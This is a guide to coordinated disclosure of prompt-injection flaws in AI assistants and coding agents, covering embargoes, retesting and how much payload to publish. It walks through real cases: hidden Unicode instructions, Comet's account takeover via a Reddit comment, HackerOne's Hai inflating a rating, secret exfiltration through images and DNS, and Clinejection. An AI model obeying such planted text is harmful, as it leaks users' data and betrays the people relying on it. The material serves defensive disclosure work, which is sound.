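FLARE-AI is promising but unfinished. When Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their comments improved the form, but nobody had measured whether vendors fixed anything sooner. A researcher should download her report, send it to each company herself unless she knows FLARE-AI delivers to that company, and ask for confirmation.

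She should also write "26 of 40 trials" in the main description, so that the count isn't lost when the report is converted to another format. FLARE-AI has an optional place for statistical evidence, but the survey's list of what reporting forms collect contains no count of trials and successes. It has only steps for repeating the flaw and a measure of how common the problem is.

The same goes for her publication plans. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether a reporter has published a flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms had a field for this.

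### Whom to tell when several companies are involved

A browser assistant may come from one company, use a second company's model and run in a third company's browser. All three might have reason to want the report, but each additional recipient could leak it. A practical rule is to tell the companies that can do something about the attack.

Both the maker of the application and the maker of the model may need to know about a vulnerability, as the case of invisible Unicode characters shows. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google's Gemini models quite reliably interpreted these characters as instructions. Google had known for more than a year and had not addressed this in the models or the API, so every application built on Gemini inherited the weakness. Sourcegraph, which makes the coding tool Amp, could still protect its own customers.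 Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph quickly addressed the problem after receiving a report on 14 June 2025, apparently by cleaning the input before it reached the model.

The blog reported the weakness to both Google and Sourcegraph, because telling only Google would have left Amp's users waiting for a fix, and telling only Sourcegraph would have left other companies' products exposed.

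People who find ordinary open-source flaws usually report them first to the project that maintains the code. Openwall, which hosts a private mailing list for Linux distributors, asks reporters to consider notifying the affected project before the list. For a flaw in the Linux kernel, they must tell the kernel's security team first and wait for a fix. This order works because a fix in the original code eventually reaches everyone. Prompt injection may never get such a fix, so the recipe-page researcher should write first to the company that makes the assistant, which can block the route her data took.

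She should tell the model's maker if the attack also works in another product that uses the model. She can test this with the same page, after checking that product's terms. If the attack works in the first assistant whichever model she selects, the weakness is more likely to be in the assistant. The browser company needs a report only if its software failed to enforce a limit or could add one that would stop the attack.

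Each company should get only the information it needs. The model's maker needs to know the hidden text, which model was tested and the results, but may not need to know how the first company's assistant handles account data. The researcher should tell each recipient who else knows, so that none of them publishes early by mistake. Before she tells the other companies, she should check that she has not signed an agreement that forbids it.

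If more than a few companies are affected, a coordinator can take over much of this work. In *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute says that a reporter who spots a problem in one system is "not looking across all the vendors". The institute's CERT/CC can look across them. It receives reports from FLARE-AI through its own coordination platform, reviews them and, if warranted, arranges disclosure with the affected companies.

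FLARE-AI's list of recipients can also include public databases of AI incidents, and the website preselects suitable recipients. Its designers intend these databases to receive only public information, while developers get the technical details. During an embargo, it is safer to deselect the databases and report to them later.

Finding the right address can take persistence. The researcher who writes Embrace The Red could not easily find where to report flaws in Amazon's AI products, so wrote to an email address on the project's GitHub page. After some correspondence, the researcher was asked to use Amazon's disclosure programme on HackerOne. If the address is uncertain, the first message should name the product and ask for a secure channel, but leave out the hidden text.

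### When an AI tool reads the report

An AI system may read the report before any person does. HackerOne's assistant, Hai, checks whether reports are in scope, filters out likely spam and writes summaries. According to HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust*, the company's triage service uses Hai even for customers who have turned it off for their staff, so a payload in a report can still reach Hai.

According to Gray Swan, an AI security company, two researchers put invisible characters in a report to HackerOne in February 2024. The report looked harmless to people, but the characters contained instructions for Hai, HackerOne's AI assistant, to rate the problem critical and recommend a top bounty, and Hai did so.

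HackerOne now says that, by default, Hai will not change data or send messages unless a person approves. This limits the damage, but a person who relies on a manipulated summary may well approve the wrong change. An analyst should read the original report before accepting a severity rating that an AI tool suggests.

The risk is greater in projects that let agents act on incoming text, as the attack on Cline showed. *GitInject* (2026) describes AI agents on GitHub that have elevated permissions over a project while they sort bug reports and review proposed code. The paper tests attacks by running real workflows in temporary projects. Posting the payload as a public bug report would also end the researcher's embargo.

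To keep the payload apart from the report, she can describe it in her own words in the main text and put the exact wording in a separate file. A suitable name for the file is "text-written-for-ai-systems.txt". Just before mentioning it, she adds a plain notice:

> The attached file contains instructions written for AI systems. It is evidence of the vulnerability described in this report.

Like the label on the page, the notice describes the attachment and mainly helps people. An AI tool that opens the attachment may still follow the instructions hidden in it.

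Making the payload useless outside the test protects the researcher better. Her hidden text asks for a note that the analyst's account should not contain. In the copy she sends, she can also replace her server's address with one ending in ".invalid" and explain that the analyst should substitute a test server. She must mention the change, since it may affect the success rate.

### Embargoed text in AI services

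The researcher may want an AI assistant to polish her report, and the vendor's engineers may want one to help write a fix. If they use an online service, they give the vulnerability's details to another company. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, asked whether this undermines an embargo in a message to the oss-security mailing list, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). He was concerned that AI companies train their models on users' prompts and might make the details easier for other users to find.

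Jacob Bachmeyer gave the strictest reply. He said people should assume that using an online AI service breaks the embargo, and should work only with models on their own machines. He argued that if maintainers routinely sent unfixed flaws to these services, attackers would find the services immensely valuable targets.

Greg Dahlman was less worried about training. The private lists connected with oss-security allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a major model, and he thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main concern. Even so, he refuses to put client data on shared services. Stanley later relayed colleagues' estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. They had also pointed out that some business licences include a promise to keep one customer's information from reaching another.

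The delay addresses the worry about training well, at least for ordinary bugs, because most users should have a patch within six months. It is less reassuring for prompt injection, where the same hidden text may still work a year later. It also doesn't address Bachmeyer's concern, since the AI company has a copy as soon as someone pastes the text.

Whether AI found the flaw is also worth reporting. Bachmeyer considers flaws found by AI to be effectively public, since somebody else can ask a similar question and get a similar result. Willy Tarreau, another participant in the discussion, increasingly treats them that way and publishes fixes without waiting. Clemens Lang of Red Hat cited duplicate reports as further evidence. Dahlman objected that it matters whether the finder used a small model on a home computer or spent tens of thousands of dollars on a large one. A researcher who used AI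 to find her attack should therefore name the model and give a rough cost, so that the vendor can judge how soon someone else might find it.

It is safest to write the report without any online AI service. If she needs help with her English, she can run a model on her own computer, or give an online service a version that leaves out the product's name, the hidden text and the route the data took. The worst choice would be to paste the whole report into the assistant she is reporting, because she is signed in and the assistant may follow the payload's instructions while correcting her grammar.

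## Agreeing a publication date and checking the fix

The researcher reported the recipe page on 2 December 2026 and now has to agree with the vendor on how long to keep the flaw secret. The embargo for the photo viewer would normally have lasted until a patch was ready. But if she waits for the browser assistant to stop obeying hidden text altogether, she may never publish, because nobody knows how to make it stop.

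An embargo helps users only if the vendor is making a change that will leave them safer when the embargo ends. Until then, they keep using the assistant without knowing that a web page can make it leak their data. The researcher should therefore find out what the vendor plans to change before discussing publication dates.

### Matching the embargo to the remedy

A vendor can block a payload's exact wording within days, but this fix does not justify a long embargo because an attacker can reword the payload.

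Closing the route by which data leaves takes longer, but the fix can still work if an attacker rewords the hidden text. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, which could run certain commands without asking the user. Four of these commands looked up internet addresses. Hidden text could make the agent put a secret in an address, and the lookup then sent the secret to the attacker's server. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog, reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed requiring approval for the four commands. Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June, 11 days later.

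Google took 28 days to fix a similar flaw in Gemini CLI, its command-line coding tool, after the security company Tracebit reported it on 27 June 2025, according to SC Media. The new version displayed each command and required approval for anything suspicious (ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool*). Another flaw took longer to fix. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, by the security company Tenable, describes hidden text that made Gemini send out a user's saved information and location. Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025 and had a reply the next day, but Google was still working on mitigations on 17 June. Google now prevents hidden text from being used to send data out through the browsing tool.

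Redesigning what an agent is allowed to do can take months, but a long embargo does not prove that a redesign took place. Noma Security reported a data-stealing prompt injection in Gemini Enterprise in June 2025 and worked with Google until November to resolve it (SC Media). Google did not publish the technical details of the fix, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was needed for engineering.

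Sometimes the remedy is only a warning. Tenable (2026) reported that an attacker could plant instructions in a shared workspace in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, and collect data that a victim requested there. Google added a warning to the interface. A warning works only if people understand it, and publishing the flaw once the warning is in place helps them do so.

Based on these dates, about a week seems reasonable for a vendor to block a phrase or add a warning, and 30 days to close a route, with one extension if the vendor can show that work is under way. A redesign of permissions might justify 90 days. If users can protect themselves by switching something off, the researcher should ask the vendor to tell users sooner.

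Vendors have good reasons to want more time. A browser assistant that could not open unfamiliar addresses would be little use, so its engineers have to find a restriction that people will tolerate. They may also find more of the problem after the first fix. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* describes an ordinary code flaw, reported on 16 December 2025. OpenAI issued an urgent fix on 23 December and further fixes on 22 and 30 January, then permitted publication on 5 February. Even a flaw with a definite cause can need three rounds of fixes, so a researcher should not assume that the first fix for a prompt injection is complete.

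### Brave's report on Comet

The best-documented example of an incomplete fix involves Comet, Perplexity's browser with an AI assistant. Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that an attacker could hide instructions in a Reddit comment and wait for a Comet user to ask for a summary of the page. The assistant then found the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail, and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could use them to take over the account.

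Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They reported the attack to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity replied with a first fix two days later. On 28 July they found that the fix was incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August they gave a week's notice that they would publish. They concluded on 13 August that the flaw "appears to be patched", and published on 20 August. After publishing, they tested again, found that Perplexity had still not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reported it again.

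Perplexity had time for more than one attempt at a fix during the 26-day embargo, but did not produce a lasting one. Two days is probably too short for the changes that Chaikin and Sahib recommended, including separating the user's request from page content and always asking before sending an email. Their timeline omits the number of retests and whether they tried new wordings on 13 August, so readers could not judge how reliable "appears to be patched" was.

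A longer embargo might not have helped much, because Perplexity probably knew about this kind of attack already. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests that Perplexity commissioned before it launched the browser, in which testers used four prompt-injection techniques to extract private information from Gmail. Trail of Bits published this in February 2026, six months after Brave's article, so for most of that time the public knew less about Comet's weaknesses than Perplexity did.

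Perplexity was less receptive to a later report that commands hidden in a link could make the assistant send out data from the user's email and calendar. It allegedly saw "no security impact" and marked the report "not applicable", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. If a vendor rejects a report this way, it sees nothing to fix, so the embargo has no purpose. The researcher can send one clearer demonstration of the harm, give notice, and publish.

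Brave gained from the publicity, but other vendors seem to have learned from it too. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Sahib is the finder, so he is describing his own influence.

### Rehberger's month of disclosures

Rehberger published 29 posts in August 2025, most of them about vulnerabilities in AI coding agents, and listed them in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*. He had already reported the flaws privately, and in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* he writes that some vendors fixed them within days while others ignored his reports for months. He published the posts to warn users and to make vendors respond faster.

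The dates below come from his posts and from Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, who listed the first fifteen.

| Product | Reported in 2025 | Vendor's response before publication | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May | Fixed on 6 June | 11 August |
| Google Jules | 21 May | Not entirely fixed; Google asked to see the article first | 13 August |
| Devin | 6 April | Acknowledged within days, then no answers | 7 August |
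| OpenHands | 13 March | Someone agreed to look at the report | 9 August |
| Windsurf | 30 May | Acknowledged within days, then no answers | After about three months |

Delaying publication helped Claude Code users. The product updates itself, so most of them had probably had the fix for two months when Rehberger explained the attack. OpenHands users got no such benefit from nearly five months of secrecy. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* records that Rehberger removed the flaw from a conference talk in March because there was no fix. He finally heard from the vendor on the day he published, which he thought might be a coincidence or the result of an email he had sent the day before.

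Willison says the flaws went unfixed because closing most of them would have made the tools much less useful. This is convincing for Devin, a coding agent with unrestricted internet access by default, but less so for OpenHands, which leaked a secret by displaying an image from an attacker's website. Rehberger suggested loading images only from trusted sites, which would inconvenience users very little. The same remedy would have closed one of the routes he found in Devin and Windsurf.

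A flaw can become more serious during an embargo, as the case of Jules, Google's coding agent, shows. Embrace The Red recounts that when Google accepted the report about invisible characters on 22 February 2024, its Gemini models were not very good at following instructions written in those characters. Gemini 2.5 was much better, and by August 2025 Jules, which runs on Gemini, would follow such instructions in a bug report and run the attacker's code. Meanwhile, Google had made Jules generally available. A vendor that postpones a fix because an attack rarely works should agree to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, and the researcher can ask for that in writing.

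Rehberger gave Google 84 days' notice of the data-theft flaws in Jules before publishing, slightly less than the customary 90. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* reports that he sent Google the text about a week early, at Google's request, and had heard nothing more about the flaws' status when he published. Letting a vendor read a draft is a sensible courtesy, since its staff can correct mistakes and prepare answers for customers, but the vendor should not be able to extend the embargo by not replying.

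### Publishing when part of an attack is fixed

Oasis Security published its attack on Claude on 18 March 2026, when Anthropic had fixed one of the three flaws involved. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes how the attack combined them. A link opened Claude with a prompt already typed in, including instructions the user couldn't see. Claude could then upload past conversations to the attacker's account, because its otherwise restricted workspace could still connect to Anthropic's servers. A flaw in the claude.com website also let an attacker buy a search advertisement that displayed a genuine Claude address but sent people to the malicious link.

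Anthropic had fixed the invisible prompt, but Luz wrote that the company was still addressing the upload route and the redirect. That statement remained in the article after an update on 27 May. Luz does not give the dates of the report or the fix, so readers cannot calculate how long the embargo lasted.

The case for publishing in March was that the attack no longer worked from end to end. But the upload route was still useful to anyone who found another way to give Claude instructions, as Oasis Security itself soon did. Its *PromptFiction* describes a link that opened Claude's desktop application and submitted the attacker's prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter. The attack then used the same upload route. Anthropic changed the application so that the user has to send the prompt, and had by then also dealt with the redirect. Oasis mentions no change to the upload route.

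Closing the upload route first would have weakened both attacks. A researcher deciding whether a partial fix is enough to justify publication should therefore check which part the vendor has fixed. If the vendor has blocked only one way for hidden text to reach the model and data can still leave, a new injection will restore the attack. A new injection will do much less harm once data can no longer leave. Neither Oasis article reports that anyone used the March publication to attack real users.

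In January 2026, the security company Miggo published a flaw in Google's Gemini after waiting for Google to fix it. An attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini about her schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many companies (The Hacker News). The dates of Miggo's report, Google's reply and the fix are not public.

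Waiting suited this flaw because Gemini and Google Calendar run on Google's servers, so users had no update to install. In the meantime, though, companies did not know to check their calendars for suspicious events that an earlier attacker might have left. The Hacker News does not explain what Google changed. Rewording the invitation might get around the fix if Google only made Gemini recognise instructions like Miggo's, but it should not help if Google stopped Gemini from creating events while reading someone else's invitation.

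### Repeating the test after a fix

Suppose the vendor tells the recipe-page researcher that it has fixed the assistant. She repeats her 40 trials and no value reaches her server. This is clearly an improvement on the earlier 26 successes, but it does not show that the attack never works.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with her result is the one that would produce 40 failures in a row 5% of the time:

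> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

The attack's true success rate could therefore be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. If 10,000 people asked the assistant to summarise the page, about 700 of them could still lose data. She would need 59 failed attacks in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%.

She should also check that the test still works. If the vendor has changed how the assistant reads pages, the hidden text may no longer reach the model. She can detect this with her hidden fact about the soup serving seven. The change could be a good fix, but someone may get around it by hiding text another way or by using visible text.

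The 7% applies only to her original wording, so to learn about other wordings she has to write and test some. If she tries ten new versions, each enough times to notice if it works, and all of them fail, the same formula with *n* = 10 gives a limit of 26%, meaning about a quarter of similar wordings could still succeed. This is optimistic because it treats an attacker's wordings as a random sample like hers, when a real attacker would study each failure and adapt.

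The researcher can learn more by testing the route directly. If the vendor says that the assistant can no longer open an address containing account data, she can ask it, as the user, to open one. This test does not depend on the model obeying hidden text, and a restriction written in ordinary code should give the same result every time. If the vendor blocks such requests only when they come from a page, she has to go back to hidden text and repeated trials.

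The same data may also be able to leak another way. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* reports that Devin could leak secrets through its terminal, its browser and images in the chat, but not through link previews in Slack. Retesting only the terminal would have missed the browser and image leaks. For the recipe page, the researcher should at least try an image, a clickable link and an address that the assistant opens itself.

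Microsoft (2026) found a gap of this kind in a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub projects. Anthropic had kept secrets away from commands that the agent ran, but not from its file-reading tool, so hidden text could make the agent open a system file containing the same secrets. Anthropic then blocked access to such files. Similarly, two researchers separately found ways past the limits on Claude Code's network connections (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*).

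If the retest fails, the researcher has to decide whether the embargo starts again. Under its 2020 policy, Project Zero added an incomplete fix to the original report instead of opening a new one (ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*). This gives vendors no reason to release a hasty fix to gain time. The rule suits cases where a reworded payload sends the same data by the same route. A different route may need different engineering, so it is fairer to report it separately with its own date.

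### When a vendor does not answer

A researcher may contact a vendor several times without getting a proper reply, as Adnan Khan did with Cline, the coding tool whose issue-sorting agent obeyed hostile text. Khan's *Clinejection* describes how anyone with a GitHub account could use the agent to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the security address again on 7 February. He received only an automatic ticket number, and published on 9 February.

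Cline responded within hours of publication and removed the vulnerable agent the same day, after 39 days of secrecy had achieved nothing. It later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that a report from 1 January should not have needed publication to get attention.

The secrecy may also have done harm. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's release system between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that somebody was already trying the attack. On 10 February an anonymous person told him that they held working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything, but it had deleted the wrong credential. Rizwan (2026) confirms in *Post-mortem* that someone used the remaining one on 17 February to publish an altered version of the command-line tool.

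The thief may have acted only after reading Khan's article, so the case does not prove that publishing was harmless. But revoking the credential correctly on 9 February would have prevented the altered release either way. When a fix includes replacing a stolen password or key, the vendor should try the old one and confirm that it fails.

If a vendor doesn't reply, a researcher can try another channel before publishing. Rehberger opened a public ticket on the OpenHands project to say that nobody was handling security reports, without describing the flaw, and someone then promised to look. CERT/CC can also contact the vendor for her. At each step, she should tell the vendor the planned publication date so that it does not come as a surprise.

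She should also test the latest version, so that she doesn't warn people about a flaw that no longer exists. The security company VerSprite never received a reply about CodeGPT, a coding assistant, but noticed that the vendor had released a new version on 27 August 2025. VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak* reports that the company tested this version and found it still vulnerable.

To put pressure on vendors earlier, Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly named the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after each report, but kept the technical details private (Willis, 2025). This could work well for prompt injection, because many people already assume that AI agents are vulnerable, and learning that one more has an open report gives an attacker little help. It would also let customers ask the vendor what it was doing about the problem. The researcher should leave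 the attack route out of such a notice, because "hidden text can make this assistant send out your notes" may be enough for someone to work out the rest.

### Several finders and several products

Three teams reported data theft through hidden text in Windsurf, another coding tool, within nine weeks. Rehberger sent his report on 30 May 2025, Tenable on 15 July and HiddenLayer, an AI security company, on 1 August, all before any of them had published. Tenable's attack used the same page-reading tool as one of Rehberger's, and both Tenable and Rehberger recommended asking the user before the tool ran.

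The Windsurf reports are better evidence for rediscovery than the months between the Preamble report and Goodside's demonstration in 2022, because two of them concern the same tool in the same product. Three teams found and reported such attacks in one summer, so an attacker could have found them too. The argument is getting stronger as people use AI to search for flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that an AI system built by the security company Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days. Those results do not measure how quickly people rediscover prompt injections, but they make a long embargo harder to defend.

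Windsurf first asked Tenable to report the flaw through HackerOne, then accepted email when Tenable said it could not. On 18 August it wrote that the flaw was in its priority queue. On 5 September it was still considering a solution and believed that existing protections helped. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes the main protection, a message asking whether the user trusts a folder's authors. Users who answer no cannot use the AI assistant in that folder. There was still no fix when Tenable published on 14 October, 91 days after reporting the flaw. HiddenLayer received no response and published three days after Tenable (HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025)).

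A vendor that receives duplicate reports of a flaw should tell each finder that others have reported it, even if it withholds their names. Otherwise one finder may publish while another is still keeping the flaw secret. Anthropic handled this well with the desktop flaw. It told Oasis that someone else had reported the flaw first, and let Oasis publish on the understanding that the other person did not intend to.

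A single attack can also affect several companies. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes one that worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The researcher should offer all of them the same date, because an article about the first product to be fixed would show attackers how to target the others. If two companies have blocked the attack and the third keeps asking for more time, she should not let it set the date for everyone. She also needs to be free to tell all the companies about the attack, which some vendors' confidentiality clauses prevent.

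When one company makes the model and another makes the application, the researcher can set a separate publication date for each. The application's maker may be able to close an attack route in 30 days, but the model's maker may never stop the model from obeying hidden text. Waiting for that would leave the application's users uninformed for no benefit.

### Publishing before the agreed date

Publishing early is easiest to defend when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then helps them by keeping it from users who might otherwise switch the assistant off. According to The Verge Today, Project Zero's policy in 2020 gave vendors seven days in such cases, allowed other flaws to be published early by mutual agreement, and offered a possible 14-day extension for a slow patch. Seven days is short for a redesign, but a vendor can usually disable a feature or warn its customers in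 that time.

A researcher needs reasonable evidence of attacks before relying on this exception. Hidden text on a public page is weak evidence, because it may be another test or may not work. Stolen data on a server or a victim's session record is much stronger. The release failures at Cline were somewhere in between, and Khan's unanswered messages justified his decision as much as those failures did.

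If somebody else publishes the same attack first, the embargo protects very little, and the researcher can tell the vendor that she will publish within a day or two. If the article describes only a similar attack, she should check whether a reader could work out hers from it.

A vendor may object that publishing a prompt injection is more dangerous than publishing an ordinary flaw, because anyone can copy a sentence. That is a good reason to withhold the text of the injection, as Rehberger did with the unfixed flaws in Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* explains which tools leaked data and what customers could do, but omits the payloads. The ease of copying is a weaker reason to hide the flaw's existence, especially when customers can disconnect an account or stop using the agent on untrusted files.

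### A date for the recipe page

The researcher proposes publishing on 11 January 2027, 40 days after her report. A 30-day deadline would fall on New Year's Day, when few people at the vendor will be working and few users will read a warning. She asks the vendor to confirm receipt within a week, say by 18 December which remedy it has chosen, and let her test any fix before announcing it.

Her public page comes down on 18 December, so she will retest on a private copy. She will repeat the 40 trials with the original hidden text and the same request, then try ten new wordings, an image and a clickable link.

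If the vendor has closed the route by 11 January, she can publish with the version number, the date and the results of the retest, including the 7% limit. If the vendor needs until March to redesign the assistant's permissions, she can keep the technical details private until then, provided that the vendor tells users on 11 January to disconnect their notes from the assistant. If the vendor refuses, she can warn users herself.

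## Deciding how much of the attack text to publish

If the vendor has closed the route by 11 January 2027, the researcher can publish, but she still has to decide whether to print her hidden text. The photo viewer's malformed image would have been safe to release once people had installed the patch, but her hidden text may still work against other companies' assistants, and one of them may read her article.

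### Opposite conclusions from one premise

Michael Bargury argues for open sharing in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025). He says that blocking one prompt does little for users because another will appear, often on the same day, and that calling the first one "fixed" gives defenders false comfort. He compares injections to malware. Any general-purpose operating system can run malicious programs, so security teams share each new variant quickly instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple. He would keep private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture, where a vendor may have taken a risk without noticing.

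Disesdi Cox, who writes about AI security, also starts from the fact that nobody can patch prompt injection, but concludes that researchers should keep successful prompts to themselves. Miessler (2025) quotes her argument at length in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* to answer it. Cox says publishing a working prompt makes nobody safer, because defenders cannot fix the underlying weakness, while an attacker can vary the prompt until a version gets through. This makes the prompt resemble a zero-day, an attack on a flaw the vendor has not yet fixed. She adds that security testers who keep a public collection of their prompts endanger every client they have had.

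Miessler replies that defences can reduce risk without removing it, and that attackers already know how to generate and vary prompts automatically. He likens published prompts to Metasploit, a public toolkit of attacks that defenders also use. His evidence is thin, since he cites research by his own AI system, whose results he calls mixed, and gives no source for his suggestion that defences might cut risk by 50% to 90%. He is more convincing about what testers do. He says the ones he knows publish techniques but hold back the exact prompts that worked on clients, and in saying so he concedes much of Cox's case.

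### When the exact words matter

Attackers gain most from new wording. TAIRC's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* cites a 2025 experiment by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the best existing attack on an agent succeeded 11% of the time and the best newly adapted one 81%. Publishing the new attack would have spared attackers the work that raised the success rate, whereas the older one would have helped them very little.

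TAIRC also cites a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and broke each model at least once. Miessler is therefore right that determined attackers don't need published prompts. But copying a prompt that took thousands of attempts to find saves an attacker a lot of work.

Timing also matters, because a published attack does most damage before the vulnerability is fixed. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 defends publication but opens with a case against it. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, to target more than 50 organisations within hours, before they had time to patch. The maker of an online assistant can often update it for all users at once, so publishing after a fix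 is less risky for these products, although the same attack may still work on a rival product.

Bargury's distinction between a prompt and an agent's architecture is useful here, although most serious findings involve both. The prompt on the recipe page is an ordinary request that nobody needs to keep secret for long. The vendor can change the architecture, which lets the assistant put account data in an address. The researcher can keep that route private until the vendor closes it, without treating every prompt that uses it as a separate vulnerability.

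Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* supports Bargury's doubts about privately reporting the general weakness, since the flaw Preamble reported to OpenAI in 2022 had no easy fix and still existed months later. But Bargury's claim that prompt injection can't be fixed may be becoming outdated. In mid-2026 Willison quoted Cat Wu as saying of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". This is a vendor's view of one product, and it doesn't rule out attacks nobody has tried. If Wu is broadly right, old prompts are becoming safer to publish, at least for Claude Code.

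The benefit to defenders depends on what they can do with a sample. McKee says that security companies can feed exploit code into an AI model and get detection rules within seconds. The malware comparison is weaker for prompts, because security teams usually publish a program's hash, as Bargury himself notes. If a single letter of a prompt changed, its hash would no longer match. dogesec, which writes about tools for threat intelligence, calls even a match on the full text brittle and prefers rules that describe how a prompt behaves.

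Defenders need examples to write such rules. An article in the AI Incident Database describes this difficulty. Anthropic had reported on misuse of its models without giving the exact prompts, so the writer could only guess what the attackers had typed and base detection rules on the guesses. Filigran's *PromptIntel* describes a service, much like the one Bargury wants, that collects hostile prompts. A connector copies their full text into security teams' own systems, along with a behavioural rule where one exists.

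### What each choice gives away

The researcher has several options between printing everything and printing nothing.

| What she publishes | What a reader can verify | What an attacker can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | Whether the attack works, and how often | Everything, after changing the address |
| An invented look-alike | Whether similar attacks work | A complete attack, though perhaps an untested one |
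| The text with a marker in place of the harmful action | Whether the assistant obeys it, but not whether data can leave | The wording and the hiding place |
| A description of the method | Whether a payload of the reader's own works | The idea, and the route if she names it |
| A sample for defenders only | Nothing, except through those defenders | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| A video | That the attack appeared to work once | Any text legible on screen |

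Publishing look-alikes instead of the real attack prompts is more useful for protecting a test than for stopping attackers. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) prints invented examples from the same templates as its test prompts and withholds the test prompts themselves. Developers therefore cannot train a model on the exact prompts in the test, but anyone can paste the examples into a chatbot.

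Replacing the harmful action with a harmless marker mainly protects bystanders. An attacker can restore a harmful action in a minute, so if the attack uses a new way of getting the model to obey, the marker version still reveals it. The marker version can also mislead people who repeat the test, because a model may readily add a phrase to a summary but refuse to send out a private note. The researcher should measure the marker version's success rate separately instead of reusing the original rate.

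0DIN's *Public Disclosures*, for example, describe how attacks work. One entry explains that an attack opens with a harmless request for a haiku, then imitates commands that clear the model's memory and makes false claims about the Geneva conventions. The entry also gives a severity rating and lists the affected models. A skilled reader could build a similar attack from this description, while a less skilled one would at least have to experiment.

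A vendor or researcher can also use a vague description to hide a weak result. TAIRC accepts this objection and proposes three documents: a public report, a restricted record with the exact payloads, and a package that lets the vendor repeat the attack. The public report would still have to include the affected version, whether the harmful action was completed or a control stopped it, and the result of any retest. This is a good answer as long as someone independent can see the restricted record, because otherwise readers have to trust whoever wrote the report.

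Sharing a sample only within a group of defenders disadvantages those outside it. Unit 42's parent company passed its findings to the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use them to protect their customers, but someone who maintains a small open-source agent may not belong to such a group. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell expects more attack research to move into private channels because AI models learn from whatever researchers publish. He accepts that newcomers will find the field harder to enter and that vendors who depend on public research will need private partners. He sees a benefit in techniques staying effective for longer, but this helps professional testers more than the users of a vulnerable assistant.

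Fussell's worry about training data applies less to a prompt-injection payload than to exploit code, because a payload in plain English never took much skill to use. Vendors can also train their models to resist published examples.

A video is good for showing why an attack matters, but viewers cannot tell from it how many attempts failed or what was in the account beforehand. It should accompany the trial counts and have a spoken or written description for people who cannot see it.

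### Articles that stop or redirect an AI reader

Antivirus software has a simple rule for ignoring articles that quote its test file, but a language model has no comparable rule for deciding that a sentence is only an example. According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, a product should react only if a file begins with the test string, has only blank characters after it, and is at most 128 characters long. An article that quotes the string is far longer, so it should not trigger a detection.

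No published account appears to show an assistant doing serious harm because it read an attack quoted in a security article. The closest documented cases involve a test string for Claude. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* printed the string so that developers could check how their applications behaved when Claude refused to continue. The string triggered a built-in stop rather than giving Claude an instruction to follow, so this was not quite prompt injection, but it worked even when Claude was only reading the text that contained it. In January 2026 a user called morattisec reported that Claude apparently stopped when given a link to the documentation page and asked what it was.

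Other people then used the string deliberately. In *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), an AI agent built on Claude reports that someone placed the string on its Wikipedia talk page. Each scheduled run that fetched the page stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The agent's operator also had to clear its stored context, which contained the string from earlier runs. The person responsible needed no technical skill, because both the string and an explanation of it were public.

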